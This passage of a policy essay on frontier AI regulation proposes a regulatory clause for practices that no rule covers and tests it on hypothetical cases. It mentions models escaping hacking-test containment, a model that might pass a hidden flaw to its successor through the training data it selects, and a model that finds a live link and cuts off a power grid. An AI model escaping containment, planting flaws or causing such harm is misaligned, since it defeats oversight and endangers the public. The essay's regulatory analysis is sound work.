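These costs change as regulators learn more. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that frontier AI regulation start mostly with principles and become more specific over time. In their driving example, a speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. A principle for AI might require developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level.

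They attach two conditions to this. Regulators and independent third parties should watch closely how developers apply the principles, possibly with some regulators working permanently in the developers' offices. Governments should also urgently build expertise, so that regulators can judge whether a developer's argument for safety is good enough. As best practices emerge, regulators can turn them into rules. Some requirements, such as which information developers must report, can be specific from the beginning.

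Schuett and colleagues say their argument assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that regulators can judge a practice more easily than they can prescribe one, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They admit that the last assumption could support either approach, because a company that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also look for loopholes in a rule. They also accept that more rules might be better from the start if their assumptions are wrong.

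American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules and moving towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. But nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry, since the technology came from the military. AI regulators have less expertise than the AI industry, so it is harder for them to start with good rules.

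The EU has followed the proposed order fairly closely, moving from the broad duties in Article 55 to the Code's detailed measures and the AI Office's guidance on external evaluations. However, experts wrote the Code before the Commission had enforced anything, so they had no decided cases to draw on and relied on their own judgement for the detail. The close oversight also came late, because the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

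The American states have adopted parts of the approach without the general principle it starts from. SB 53 specifies what developers must publish, which Schuett and colleagues thought was possible early on. But it sets no required level of safety, so California has no general principle from which an agency could develop rules. New York's rulemaking office and Illinois's audits will provide some of the oversight. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would move California directly to a specific monitoring duty.

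A specific duty to contain hacking tests now seems justified. Models from two companies have escaped from such tests, developers run these tests often, and isolation is a well-understood precaution, even if it sometimes fails. There is much less experience with models that help to train their successors, so a general principle is more suitable there.

### A model clause

A drafter can combine several of these methods in one clause. The version below is for a statute or regulation, and "the Office" is the regulator.

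> 1. This clause applies when this standard neither addresses nor deliberately excludes a practice that could cause serious harm.
> 2. A developer that identifies such a practice must notify the Office within 5 days and take reasonable precautions until the Office rules.
> 3. The Office must rule within 30 days, relying in order on (a) the rules for similar cases, (b) the purpose of this standard and (c) accepted industry practice.
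> 4. The ruling binds all developers once it is published.
> 5. The Office may not penalise a developer for earlier conduct if the developer notified it on time and acted in good faith.
> 6. The Office must publish each ruling and its reasons within 10 days, leaving out only details that would endanger security.

The order of sources comes from IAS 8, and the Office's role comes from special conditions. Unlike a special condition, a ruling applies to everyone, as a Swiss judge's rule should. The protection in paragraph 5 is an information-forcing default, because developers get it only by telling the Office what they know.

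### Three test cases

Suppose the company in the invented case notices before its hacking test that the test machines can reach the internet. It notifies the Office two days later and disconnects the machines in the meantime. The standard requires staff to examine malware on isolated machines, so the Office treats that rule as the similar case. On day 20, it rules that developers must isolate any model with advanced hacking ability during tests. The supplier keeps its records, and every other developer learns of the duty without having an accident first.

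**A model that chooses training data.** A developer lets a model select and rewrite the documents that will train its successor, and nobody checks the result. The developer worries that the model could pass on a hidden flaw, so it notifies the Office and starts having staff review a sample. No rule covers anything similar, so the Office relies on the standard's purpose of preventing serious harm from models. On day 28, it requires every developer to review a random sample of each batch.

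The clause works for this developer but less well for a competitor that had used the same method for a year. The competitor never considered whether the method was risky, so it hadn't "identified" anything and had no duty to notify. It must follow the ruling from now on, but it gained a year of cheaper training by not considering the risk.

A developer wants to know whether a new model could take control of a power grid. The developer sets up a copy of the grid's control software, notifies the Office in the morning, takes the precautions it considers reasonable, and runs the test that afternoon. Nobody has noticed that the copy still has a maintenance link to the real grid. The model finds the link and cuts off power to two million people for three days.

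The clause handles this case badly. The Office had 30 days to rule on a test that lasted a few hours, so its ruling could only protect people from later tests. Until the Office ruled, the developer decided for itself which precautions were reasonable. If it acted in good faith, paragraph 5 prevents the Office from penalising it, although the hospitals and businesses that lost power could still sue.

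### The revised clause

The revision adds a pause for the most dangerous practices and removes the advantage of not looking for risks. It also sets a deadline for turning rulings into ordinary rules, so that the rulings don't accumulate for years as the conditions for aircraft batteries did.

> 1. This clause applies when this standard neither addresses nor deliberately excludes a practice that could cause serious harm.
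> 2. A developer that knows or should know of such a practice must notify the Office within 5 days and take reasonable precautions until it rules.
> 3. If the practice could kill people or disable an essential service, the developer must not start or continue it without the Office's permission. The Office must give a provisional ruling within 3 working days.
> 4. The Office must give a final ruling within 30 days, relying in order on (a) the rules for similar cases, (b) the purpose of this standard and (c) accepted industry practice.
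> 5. The ruling binds all developers from publication. Within two years, the Office must propose an amendment to this standard or withdraw the ruling.
> 6. The Office may not penalise a developer for earlier conduct if the developer notified it on time, obeyed paragraph 3 and acted in good faith.
> 7. The Office must publish each ruling and its reasons within 10 days, leaving out only details that would endanger security.

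In the power-grid case, the developer now has to wait. The Office's engineers can ask how the copy connects to other systems, and the provisional ruling can require an independent check for live links. The engineers might still miss the maintenance link, as aviation regulators missed the weakness in the 787's battery, but someone other than the developer would at least have looked for it.

The competitor in the training-data case could now be penalised if a competent developer would have recognised the risk. The company in the first case may have to delay its hacking test, because an attack on a firm that supplies hospitals could disable an essential service. The delay would last at most three working days, which is short compared with the weeks the company spent planning the test.

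If the Office misses the three-day deadline, the developer still can't start. Treating a late answer as permission, as some approval systems do, would let the most dangerous tests go ahead whenever the Office was busiest. But the Office could then block a project indefinitely by doing nothing, so a developer should be able to ask a court to order a decision. In ordinary cases, a late ruling does less damage, because the developer can continue with reasonable precautions.

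The Office would need enough staff to meet these deadlines. If eight developers each sent five notices a month, it would receive 480 a year. At 60 hours each, these would take 28,800 hours, or the full-time work of about 17 people. The number of notices should fall as published rulings settle common questions, but "serious harm" is vague enough that cautious developers might report almost everything at first. The Office could reduce unnecessary notices by publishing examples of what developers don't need to report.

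A company can't give a regulator new powers by copying the clause into its own framework. It could instead name its board's safety committee as the decision-maker, and SB 53 would then require the company to follow the procedure. But the committee would be judging its own company's projects, and its rulings would bind nobody else. New York's office might adopt parts of the clause as a regulation, if it has the authority. In the EU, the AI Office could answer new questions quickly through its guidance on the Code, but that guidance can't add to the duties in the AI Act.
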